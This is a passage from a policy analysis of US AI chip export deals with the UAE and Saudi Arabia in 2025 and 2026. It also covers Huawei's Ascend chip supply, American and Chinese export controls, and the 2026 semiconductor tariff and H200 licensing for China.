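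Each company received about 2.7 times what the abandoned rule would have allowed its whole country through ordinary licences over three years. But if G42 had gained approved status under that rule, it could have held, by the end of 2026, about twice what the November decision allowed. The Trump administration had talked about far larger sales than the Biden administration, but its first approvals were within what the old rule would have permitted a company with good enough security.

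The approvals were also small compared with the companies' plans. Soliman estimates that a gigawatt of computing needs about 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would need about 70 megawatts. Just Security estimates 100 megawatts. By either estimate, G42 was allowed enough chips to fill no more than 2 percent of the planned campus. Humain announced on the day of the approvals that it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips for data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United States, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*. Its licence covered about 6 percent of them. Both companies had received some chips by May 2026.

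### Tying the Gulf to American technology

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the UAE agreement would extend American technology to "an important strategic partner in the region". In an article quoted in the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, Soliman argues more broadly that Gulf data centres that use American chips and work with American companies can serve the Middle East, Africa and South Asia before China's technology spreads there. A customer that has built its software around Nvidia's chips would find it expensive to switch to Huawei's.

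Supporters also warn that a refusal would drive Abu Dhabi towards Beijing, The Jerusalem Post reports. They can point to how G42 responded when offered American technology. In June 2024 Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, called Microsoft's investment in G42 a "positive development" because it had pushed Huawei out, according to Fortune (2024). The BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'* also found that the UAE had scaled back some Chinese-backed projects and relied less on Huawei's equipment.

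G42's removal of its Chinese equipment is good evidence that American chips can change a Gulf company's behaviour. But G42 did this while the United States was still holding back most of the chips it wanted, so the episode supports selling chips in return for specific changes better than promising large numbers in advance. Huawei was also short of chips, so a Gulf government that turned away from Nvidia in 2025 could not have replaced its chips at anything like the planned scale.

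Gulf investors have backed French technology as well as American companies. MGX has put more money into a data centre near Paris built around the French AI developer Mistral, and the Saudi oil company Aramco has invested in Pasqal, a French quantum computing firm. Just Security describes these deals as a way to keep options outside both the American and the Chinese industries. The UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, denies that his country is hedging.

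### Leaks to China and Chinese customers

The most serious accusation against G42 is that it passed technology to Huawei, which China then used to improve its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The accusation comes from a 2022 US intelligence assessment that the Financial Times reported on in October 2025. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank critical of the UAE's ties to China, says the improved missiles reportedly outrange some American ones. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory", according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). The intelligence remains secret, so outsiders cannot check it.

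The approvals of November 2025 came less than a month after this report and upset some American defence and security officials. One former senior official told Middle East Eye, "I don't think the UAE is going to be loyal to the US." Sam Winter-Levy, a co-author of the Carnegie study, told Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* that America's adversaries might obtain sensitive intellectual property through the Gulf or use American AI systems there.

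G42 has responded with a tracking system that it calls a common operating picture. The UAE Embassy says the system uses cryptography to record every job run on a cluster, so that American officials can check in real time who is using the chips. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, praised the system to Congress in February 2026 as a voluntary step that would give an "unprecedented level of transparency".

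A system like this could reveal a Chinese developer renting time under another company's name, if the records were complete and the customer checks honest. It is still a pilot, and G42 runs it. *American National Security for Sale*, by Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, objects that G42 is in a position to shape the standards by which Washington will judge it. The system also would not have stopped the transfer alleged in 2022, which involved technical knowledge rather than the use of a data centre.

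American limits on Chinese customers also had a legal weakness. They were conditions of the export licences, so they could disappear if Washington stopped requiring a licence. Just Security raised this objection in July 2026, when BIS exempted some sales to the UAE.

### Data centres within range of Iran

Chips in the Gulf are more exposed to missile attacks than chips in Texas. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. Iran's military also threatened the Stargate campus. Critics had warned of such attacks, and some supporters had hoped that American investment would make Washington more committed to defending the Gulf.

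The risk of Iranian attack raises costs even for sites that are never hit. The Carnegie study considered a short war that delayed Emirati projects by six months, raised construction costs (excluding computing equipment) by 10 percent and added a yearly insurance premium of 0.5 percent of the investment. These changes put the UAE about 1.7 percent behind the United States, and a longer war put it 7.8 percent behind. On the $35 billion site in the example above, the 0.5 percent premium alone would be $175 million a year, which would cancel out the entire saving on electricity.

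Satellite images suggest that work on the Stargate campus continued during the fighting, according to Just Security. A state-backed company can accept losses that would put off a private one. American cloud companies, which were to receive 80 percent of the UAE's chips under the May draft, have more choice about where to build.

### Who needs whom

Critics also feared that the United States was giving away its bargaining power. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* quotes the charge that the deals sold "the most critical infrastructure of the 21st century" to the highest bidder and would take data centres away from the United States. Supporters reply that Gulf money will build capacity in both the Gulf and the United States. Brett McGurk, who handled Middle East policy in the Biden White House and now advises Cisco, one of the Stargate UAE partners, said Gulf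 states were prepared to reinvest "dollar for dollar" in American data centres.

The UAE's matching promise partly answers the complaint about lost data centres, but it is hard to enforce. The United States gains little if the UAE fulfils it by financing projects that other investors would have paid for anyway. The promise also does not answer the complaint about bargaining power. The Carnegie study argues that a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real harm by threatening to switch it off. The Abu Dhabi campus alone could hold such a share. Epoch AI expects AI data centres to draw more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, so the campus's 5 gigawatts would be a little under 5 percent.

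For the moment, the Gulf states depended more on the United States than it did on them. Gulf companies needed Washington's approval for each new batch of chips, and the Commerce Department had used the delay before November to press for investment. The fixed delivery timetable Soliman requested would help builders plan but give American officials fewer chances to apply pressure. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, takes a middle position, arguing that the deals can give the United States a lasting advantage only if formal oversight and a consistent international framework replace one-off bargains.

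Some critics doubt that Washington was bargaining in the national interest. Four days before Trump's inauguration, an entity linked to G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun, reportedly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. The Senate Banking Democrats list ten later decisions that benefited the UAE, including the November approval, and say these decisions raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. The list shows the order of events but not that the investment caused any of the decisions. G42 also waited ten months after the inauguration and then received about a third of the chips it had wanted for a single year, less than one would expect if the investment had decided the outcome.

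Congress had not decided how much of this policy to leave to the president. Hancock (2026) reported in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* that the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, urged Congress in November 2026 to pass several bills on chip controls. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wanted controls in the annual defence bill, Hancock also reported. Soliman told Hancock that the Gulf deals were secure because they rested on agreements between governments. But access to the chips still depended on the US executive branch, which had changed its terms for the Gulf several times since 2023.

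## Chinese chips and China's own export controls, 2025 and 2026

Supporters of the Gulf sales often argue that countries denied American chips will buy Chinese ones. Huawei has offered its Ascend AI chips in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Egypt since 2025, but by September 2026 nobody had confirmed a completed export. China has meanwhile built its own export controls, so a country that wants both American and Chinese technology must follow two sets of rules.

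### How powerful the Ascend chips are

In September 2025 Huawei published the speeds of its current and planned chips. The table converts them into total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip performance used in US export controls.

| Chip | On sale from | TPP | Compared with an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,800 | 0.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 (planned) | 8,000 | 0.5 |
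| Huawei Ascend 960 | 2027 (planned) | 16,000 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia GB300, one processor | 2025 | 60,000 | 3.8 |

The 950DT scores lower than the older 910C, which joins two processors in one package. But the 950DT has faster memory and supports more compact number formats, which both help with running trained models. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) confirms that the 960 will go on sale in 2027 and that Huawei still trails Nvidia's best chips. At its planned speed, the 960 would match a chip Nvidia launched five years earlier.

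Huawei compensates by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 of its 910C chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the system had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack but drew about four times the electricity, or 2.3 times as much for the same work. A Gulf operator could afford the extra electricity. In the one-gigawatt example above, multiplying the electricity bill by 2.3 would add about 9 percent to the total yearly cost, before the cost of extra cooling and larger buildings. Getting enough chips would be harder.

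### How many Huawei can make

Huawei does not publish its output. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026. If it met that target, the total would be:

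600,000 × 12,800 ≈ 7.7 billion TPP

That equals about 490,000 H100s. The May 2025 draft agreement would have let the UAE alone import about four times that much computing power each year.

Fabrication is one limit on Chinese chip production. Huawei relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. SMIC uses older machines that must expose the same layer of a chip several times, which is slower and ruins more chips.

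By late 2026, memory had become the tighter limit. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company made high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei was shipping memory under its own name without saying who made it. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reported that in December the company asked prospective buyers of the 960DT, a version of the 960, to supply their own memory. Under the American memory controls of December 2024, a foreign customer who bought memory elsewhere would need permission from BIS to send it to Huawei for assembly.

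Huawei researchers plan to present a custom memory design at a conference in February 2027, with a connection twice as wide as that of HBM4, the current standard. The design is still far from mass production, but a working Chinese supply would remove much of the bottleneck.

The shortage has also made Chinese chips more expensive. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Huawei had raised the indicated price of a 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20 to 50 percent above quotes from two months earlier. Cambricon, Huawei's main Chinese rival, had raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent, and the smaller companies MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised prices by similar amounts. Anthropic's figures from January 2025 imply a price of about $23,500 for an H100. At these prices, the 950DT costs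 roughly three times as much as the H100 per unit of computing power, though the comparison is rough because the prices are 20 months apart and the 950DT has more memory.

### Why so few are left for export

Chinese customers take nearly everything. The 910C had sold out in China by August 2026, and domestic chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200, according to Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*. (Washington has allowed some H200 sales to China on conditions.)

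Beijing has added to this demand by steering buyers away from Nvidia. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, the chip the company had designed to fit the American limits. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China, the Financial Times reported. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed.

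The policy worked at home. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, June 2026) described the two companies as set to dominate while Nvidia retreated. Some analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90 percent of the domestic market (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*). Even at that share, China could still be short of chips. Each Chinese data centre that gives up Nvidia also competes with Malaysia or Egypt for Huawei's output.

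### What became of the offers abroad

| Place and date | Offer or plan | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf and Southeast Asia, 2025 | A couple of thousand older Ascend chips | No completed sale |
| Malaysia, May 2025 | A deputy minister announced 3,000 Ascend chips | Her office withdrew the statement the next day |
| South Korea, 2025 | Huawei promoted the 950 series | No confirmed sale |
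| Russia, May 2026 | Sberbank sought China's most advanced chips | Inconclusive talks |
| Latin America, June 2026 | Huawei was considering offering Ascend chips | No confirmed sale |
| Egypt, August 2026 | 2,008 Ascend chips, installed within 12 months | Egypt announced a data centre with Nvidia technology in September |
| Malaysia, September 2026 | The 910C for a $494 million state project | No supplier chosen by 8 September |

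In 2025 Huawei offered Gulf and Southeast Asian buyers only its second-best AI chip because it could not make enough of the 910C, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). Huawei has also shown interest in Latin America, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026).

In its most detailed bid, for Egypt, Huawei proposed 1,408 chips from the 950 series for training models and another 600 for running them, which would be either 950-series chips or older 910Bs. If all 2,008 were 950DTs, the order would total about 16 million TPP, equivalent to roughly 1,000 H100s. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had treated orders of up to 1,700 H100s as too small to need a licence in most countries.

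The State Department nevertheless tried to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before President Xi Jinping visited Cairo on 1 September. After Xi left, Egypt's communications minister met American data-centre developers, and Egypt soon announced a 200-megawatt site worth $1 billion (Lee 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). A fully equipped site of that size would cost about $7 billion at the earlier estimate of $35 billion a gigawatt, so the $1 billion may cover only the buildings or a first phase. Even $1 billion of fully equipped capacity would include about 14,000 GB300s, with some 50 times the computing power that Huawei offered.

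Egypt appears to have gained from Huawei's bid without having to accept it. Egypt might have obtained Nvidia chips anyway, but the order of events suggests that a Chinese offer can improve a government's bargaining position with Washington long before China can supply chips in bulk.

Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that Malaysia's government was leaning towards Huawei chips for a project to keep national data under Malaysian control. A fuller version, *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), adds that Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to formally choose Chinese AI chips over American ones. One person familiar with the discussions said the government saw the decision as purely commercial. *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for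 MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) noted that the number of chips was unclear.

At $37,000 each, Malaysia's whole budget would buy about 13,000 cards. That is about 2 percent of Huawei's production target for 2026, so Huawei could probably fill the order if Beijing wanted a foreign success enough to make Chinese customers wait. Huawei could not supply a campus as large as Abu Dhabi's in the same way.

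### The American warning about Ascend chips

The US government has tried to make Huawei's Ascend chips legally risky to use as well as scarce. On 13 May 2025, when the Trump administration announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department said that using them "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025).

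The claim rests on General Prohibition 10 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item while knowing that someone broke the regulations in connection with it. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) applies this to Chinese chips as follows:

1. Engineers probably designed the chip with American software, or a plant made it with tools derived from American technology, so the EAR covers it.
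2. Huawei therefore probably needed a licence to send its design to the plant, and the plant needed one to send back the finished chips.
3. Without those licences, the chip is the product of a violation.
4. BIS has now told the world so, which means that later buyers and users cannot plead ignorance.

BIS named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D but said the list was not exhaustive. The guidance covers any chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds and comes from a company based in China, Macau or another D:5 country, or from a subsidiary of such a company. The 950DT's TPP of 8,000 is well above the main threshold of 4,800. Penalties include fines, prison and loss of export privileges.

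BIS's published guidance was softer than its first announcement. BIS warned that using the chips "risks violating" the controls and told companies to ask suppliers for proof of the necessary licences. It also promised not to punish anyone who obtained a chip solely to test it. Commercial buyers would still struggle to comply, since Huawei is unlikely to be able to produce such licences. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* advised that the guidance amounted to a prohibition for Americans and foreigners alike, with no licence exception available.

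BIS officials then interpreted the rule more broadly in meetings with industry. According to Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, they said that supplying a part for someone else's Ascend server or updating software that supports the chip could break the rule. Lichtenbaum, a lawyer and former Commerce Department official, doubted the legal basis because a company that sells a cable or a cooling unit is not obviously using or servicing the chip. BIS had used the same prohibition after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when it published a list of aircraft flown to Russia and so put every maintenance company on notice.

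China demanded that BIS withdraw the guidance and called it "unilateral bullying", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips* (2025). China's commerce ministry also warned that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might break China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A Malaysian company that had ordered Ascend chips could therefore face trouble in China if it cancelled the order and cited the guidance, or in the United States if it kept the order.

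The threat works best against companies that need American goods. A Malaysian data-centre operator would lose access to Nvidia chips if it lost its export privileges, but a ministry that already expects Washington to refuse it has less to fear. In Egypt, American officials responded to Huawei with a competing offer, which suggests they did not expect the guidance to be enough.

### Rare earths and foreign-made goods

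In October 2025 China extended its export controls to five more rare earths and, for the first time, to certain products made abroad. The United States makes the same kind of claim over foreign goods through its foreign direct product rules. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export listed magnets and other materials if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value, or if the producer had used Chinese rare-earth technology. China also said it would review case by case any application connected with making advanced chips, or with AI that had potential military uses.

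Chipmaking machines contain such magnets, so Beijing could have applied its controls to ASML in the Netherlands or a plant in Taiwan even if China shipped nothing to them directly. The 0.1 percent threshold was also far stricter than the 10 percent threshold the United States applies to Iran.

China suspended the measures in November 2025 after Xi met President Donald Trump in South Korea. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists six suspended notices, which also cover superhard materials and lithium-battery technology. The pause was to end on 10 November 2026, but on 9 November China extended it to 10 January 2027 while the two governments negotiated a longer trade agreement, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The rules on foreign-made goods were therefore not in force in early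 December 2026, but China could bring them back within weeks.

China never suspended its earlier controls. Since April 2025, exporters have needed a licence for seven other rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

A separate Chinese rule of December 2024 banned most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and threatened penalties for companies in other countries that passed them on. The commerce ministry's notice of 23 November 2026 suspended the relevant clause until 27 January 2027. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) calls this temporary relief. Third countries also benefit during the suspension, since many of them buy equipment from companies that need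 these minerals.

### The draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 and require permission for the other 26. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited group includes the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure. The draft also covers methods for designing AI chips with stacked circuits. The controls would apply to know-how, so they would not by themselves stop Huawei from selling finished Ascend chips.

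Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not directed at any country. Where a model runs matters most for a third country. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers installing a model that contains restricted technology on overseas servers, but not using one through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology that a developer has already made public and proposes simpler licensing for open releases.

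A Saudi ministry that wants to run a closed Chinese model on its own machines might therefore need Beijing's permission. It would not need permission to use the same model over the internet, but its data would then go to servers that the Chinese provider chooses. The AI Diffusion Rule had made almost the same distinction for American models.

China's list of controls on 23 AI technologies was still a draft in early December 2026, but companies have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. Their quick approval suggests that Beijing wants Chinese models to keep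 spreading but also wants the power to stop particular ones.

### Chinese models on American chips

Chinese models have spread abroad much faster than Chinese chips. Many of the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run the trained model. Researchers at MIT and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face found that new Chinese open models had 17 percent of downloads over a year, compared with just under 16 percent for American ones, the Financial Times reported in November 2025.

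These models usually run on American hardware. Microsoft and Amazon both added DeepSeek's R1 to their cloud services in early 2025. G42 had given up Chinese equipment but could still build on a Chinese model. In September 2025 it and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen and served on chips from the American company Cerebras.

American rules mostly don't restrict Saudi companies' use of Chinese models. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to a data centre might need a licence if the operator used them to train models for companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country, according to a summary by the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The situation is different when a Saudi company downloads Qwen and runs it for Saudi customers, because no Chinese company receives the computing power.

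### What a third country can combine

The table shows how the rules applied in early December 2026 to a country such as Saudi Arabia or Malaysia.

| Combination | In law | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips in a data centre, Huawei equipment in the national phone network | No general American ban | Common, though Washington may raise it in talks |
| Nvidia chips and Huawei network equipment in the same data centre | Depends on the terms of the American licence | Risky; G42 removed its Chinese equipment |
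| Nvidia and Ascend chips owned by one operator | The Ascend chips probably breach General Prohibition 10 | The operator could lose its Nvidia supply |
| Nvidia chips in a Chinese cloud company's local data centre | The headquarters test requires a licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse | Lawful access is very unlikely |
| A Chinese open-weight model on Nvidia chips, for local customers | Generally allowed by both sides | Common and cheap |
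| A closed Chinese model installed on local servers | May need Chinese permission under the draft | Depends on Beijing |
| A Chinese model used over the internet | Outside the draft Chinese controls | Easy, but data may leave the country |

A government can therefore mix suppliers most easily if different companies run each supplier's chips in separate buildings. Malaysia could put Ascend chips in a state data centre and leave Nvidia chips to private operators. This would give the private operators some legal protection, but BIS could still respond to the state's use of Ascend by tightening licences for the whole country. The country would also have to maintain two sets of software, because code written for Nvidia chips often needs substantial work before it runs well on Ascend.

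Chinese companies have dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but Lee found that many concern surveillance and smart cities. The largest with a published value was a $206 million joint venture in 2022. Gulf governments have in effect kept Chinese technology in the areas where it does the least harm to their relations with Washington.

### The argument over whether China will fill the gap

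Nvidia feared in May 2025 that limits on American sales would let Chinese platforms fill the void, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips*. Lennart Heim answered the same warning about the AI Diffusion Rule by arguing that China had too few chips, and his argument has held up for nearly two years. Huawei's largest documented foreign bid was for the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s.

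To show that US refusals are already shifting markets to China, Nvidia's side would need to identify a buyer that Washington turned down and that then received a comparable number of Chinese chips. A letter of intent would not be enough, because the buyer would have to be using the chips for real work and, ideally, order more. Malaysia's state project would be some evidence if it went ahead, but it would involve at most 13,000 chips, which would replace only a small part of what the country's private data centres buy.

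Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also argued that, in the longer term, selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. On this view, a ban guarantees Huawei customers at home, and Huawei uses their money to build the capacity to export later. Present shortages do not refute this argument. But Beijing's own orders to avoid Nvidia gave Huawei many of those customers, so Huang would need to show that Huawei would have grown more slowly if Washington had allowed unrestricted sales.

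Supporters of tight controls have to show that the shortage of Chinese chips will last. The best indicator is China's output of high-bandwidth memory, followed by the number of Ascend chips Huawei can export without making Chinese customers wait. Supporters would also need evidence that buyers who are denied American chips wait for them or go without, rather than accept weaker Chinese chips good enough to run open-weight models.

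In November 2026, Nvidia halted shipments to Southeast Asia during an American crackdown on Chinese access to AI chips there, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). The halt tests the claim that China can supply the chips that American companies do not. If Huawei cannot win large orders in Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia while its main competitor is absent, that claim will look weak for at least another year.

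## Tariffs, payments and alliances as terms of access, 2025 and 2026

An American import tariff does not normally apply to chips shipped from Taiwan to China. In January 2026 the Trump administration made it apply to certain chips by requiring them to pass through the United States first. The administration also threatened tariffs to get promises on export controls from other governments, and for a few weeks it considered requiring the largest foreign buyers of chips to invest in the United States.

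### Why the government used an import tax

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for export licences. Lawyers soon questioned the arrangement. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said later that month that the government had published no regulation to put the deal into effect.

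On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. This time the government's share would be 25 percent (Roll Call, *chip export bill advances in house foreign affairs*, 2026). An import duty avoids the plainest form of both legal objections, but a court might still ask whether a tariff that falls almost entirely on goods bound for export is in effect an export tax.

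### The semiconductor tariff of January 2026

Trump imposed the 25 percent tariff on 14 January 2026 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. His proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), cites American dependence on foreign factories as the reason. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully makes only about 10 percent of the chips it needs.

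The tariff covers very few chips. A chip must fall into one of two narrow bands, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, an analysis by the law firm:

- a total processing performance (TPP) between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second

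The H200 falls into the first band and AMD's MI325X into the second. The table compares them with other chips and shows which could qualify for the easier China licensing policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced at the same time.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | In a tariff band? | Within the performance limits for China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
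| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No | No |
| Nvidia GB300, one processor | 60,000 | 8,000 | No | No |

Even an H200 is exempt from the tariff if it is imported for an American data centre, repairs, research, a startup, consumer products, civilian industry or the public sector. These exemptions cover almost every reason an American company might buy one. White & Case concluded that the tariff was unlikely to apply to chips that stay in the country. The tariff therefore does little to address the problem described in the proclamation, since an American cloud company can still import any number of Taiwanese chips without paying it.

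In the proclamation, Trump reserved the right to impose a second phase of broader tariffs at a "significant" rate, with relief for companies that invest in American chipmaking. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also had to report by 1 July on the market for data-centre chips, so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. That report had not appeared by late August, and the data-centre exemption was still in place (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). On 2 September Lutnick said the government was working on a "targeted" chip tariff and that companies manufacturing abroad should expect to pay (Ma, 2026, *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism*).

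### From Taiwan to China through the United States

An H200 sold lawfully to a company in Shanghai takes this route:

1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan.
2. Nvidia brings it into the United States and pays 25 percent of its import value, because a sale to China is not an exempt use.
3. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from the batch to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence application states.
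4. Nvidia exports the chip to China under a BIS licence.

Nvidia cannot avoid the duty by shipping directly from Taiwan, because the easier licensing policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes that it will refuse shipments to China from anywhere else. The proclamation also rules out drawback, the refund of duty that customs law often allows when an importer sends goods abroad again. Nor can a company avoid the duty by testing the chips in a foreign trade zone, a site on American soil where goods can be held duty-free. The BIS rule requires testing inside the "customs territory" of the United States, which legally excludes these zones.

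The duty on a chip with an import value of $30,000 is $7,500. The tariff also applies to products that contain a covered chip, so the duty on a complete server would be 25 percent of its whole value, including the casing and cooling.

### The H200 rule

The licensing policy took effect on 15 January 2026, the same day as the tariff. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and were already on sale in the United States. Memory bandwidth is important for running large models, and the US government had already used it as a test in April 2025. Nvidia disclosed that month that it needed a licence to sell China its H20 chip, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory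 bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two.

The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American customers. The Chinese buyer must have physical security and screen its customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The buyer may not share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the application.

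For each product, a company may send China and Macau no more than half the computing power it has shipped to American customers for domestic use since the product went on sale. If Nvidia had sold one million H200s for use in the United States, it could send China up to 500,000. American companies are replacing the H200 with newer chips, so total American sales, and therefore the cap, should grow more and more slowly.

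The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned companies in third countries. Alibaba can apply to put H200s in a data centre in Hangzhou with a fair chance of success, but BIS would normally refuse the same chips for an Alibaba data centre in Riyadh or Kuala Lumpur. BIS gives no reason for the difference, though part of the reason may be that Trump's announcement promised chips only to customers in China. The refusal also protects American cloud companies from Chinese rivals with Nvidia hardware in markets such as the Gulf, and it makes the 50 percent cap easier to enforce, since BIS only has to count shipments to two destinations.

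Saudi Arabia cannot expect a Chinese cloud company to own Nvidia chips there, even though the same company may lawfully buy them for its home market.

### Licences granted and chips delivered

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that BIS normally keeps confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main buyers:

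| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 |

These add up to 572,000, which leaves about 308,000 for other buyers. If all the approved chips were at least as powerful as an H200, they would total about 14 billion TPP, more than three times what G42 and Humain together received permission to buy in November 2025. By that measure, Washington was more generous to Chinese companies than to its Gulf partners, though it offered the Gulf newer chips.

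The Defense Department had designated some of the buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, as Chinese military companies. The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts to help with its sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people, that BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

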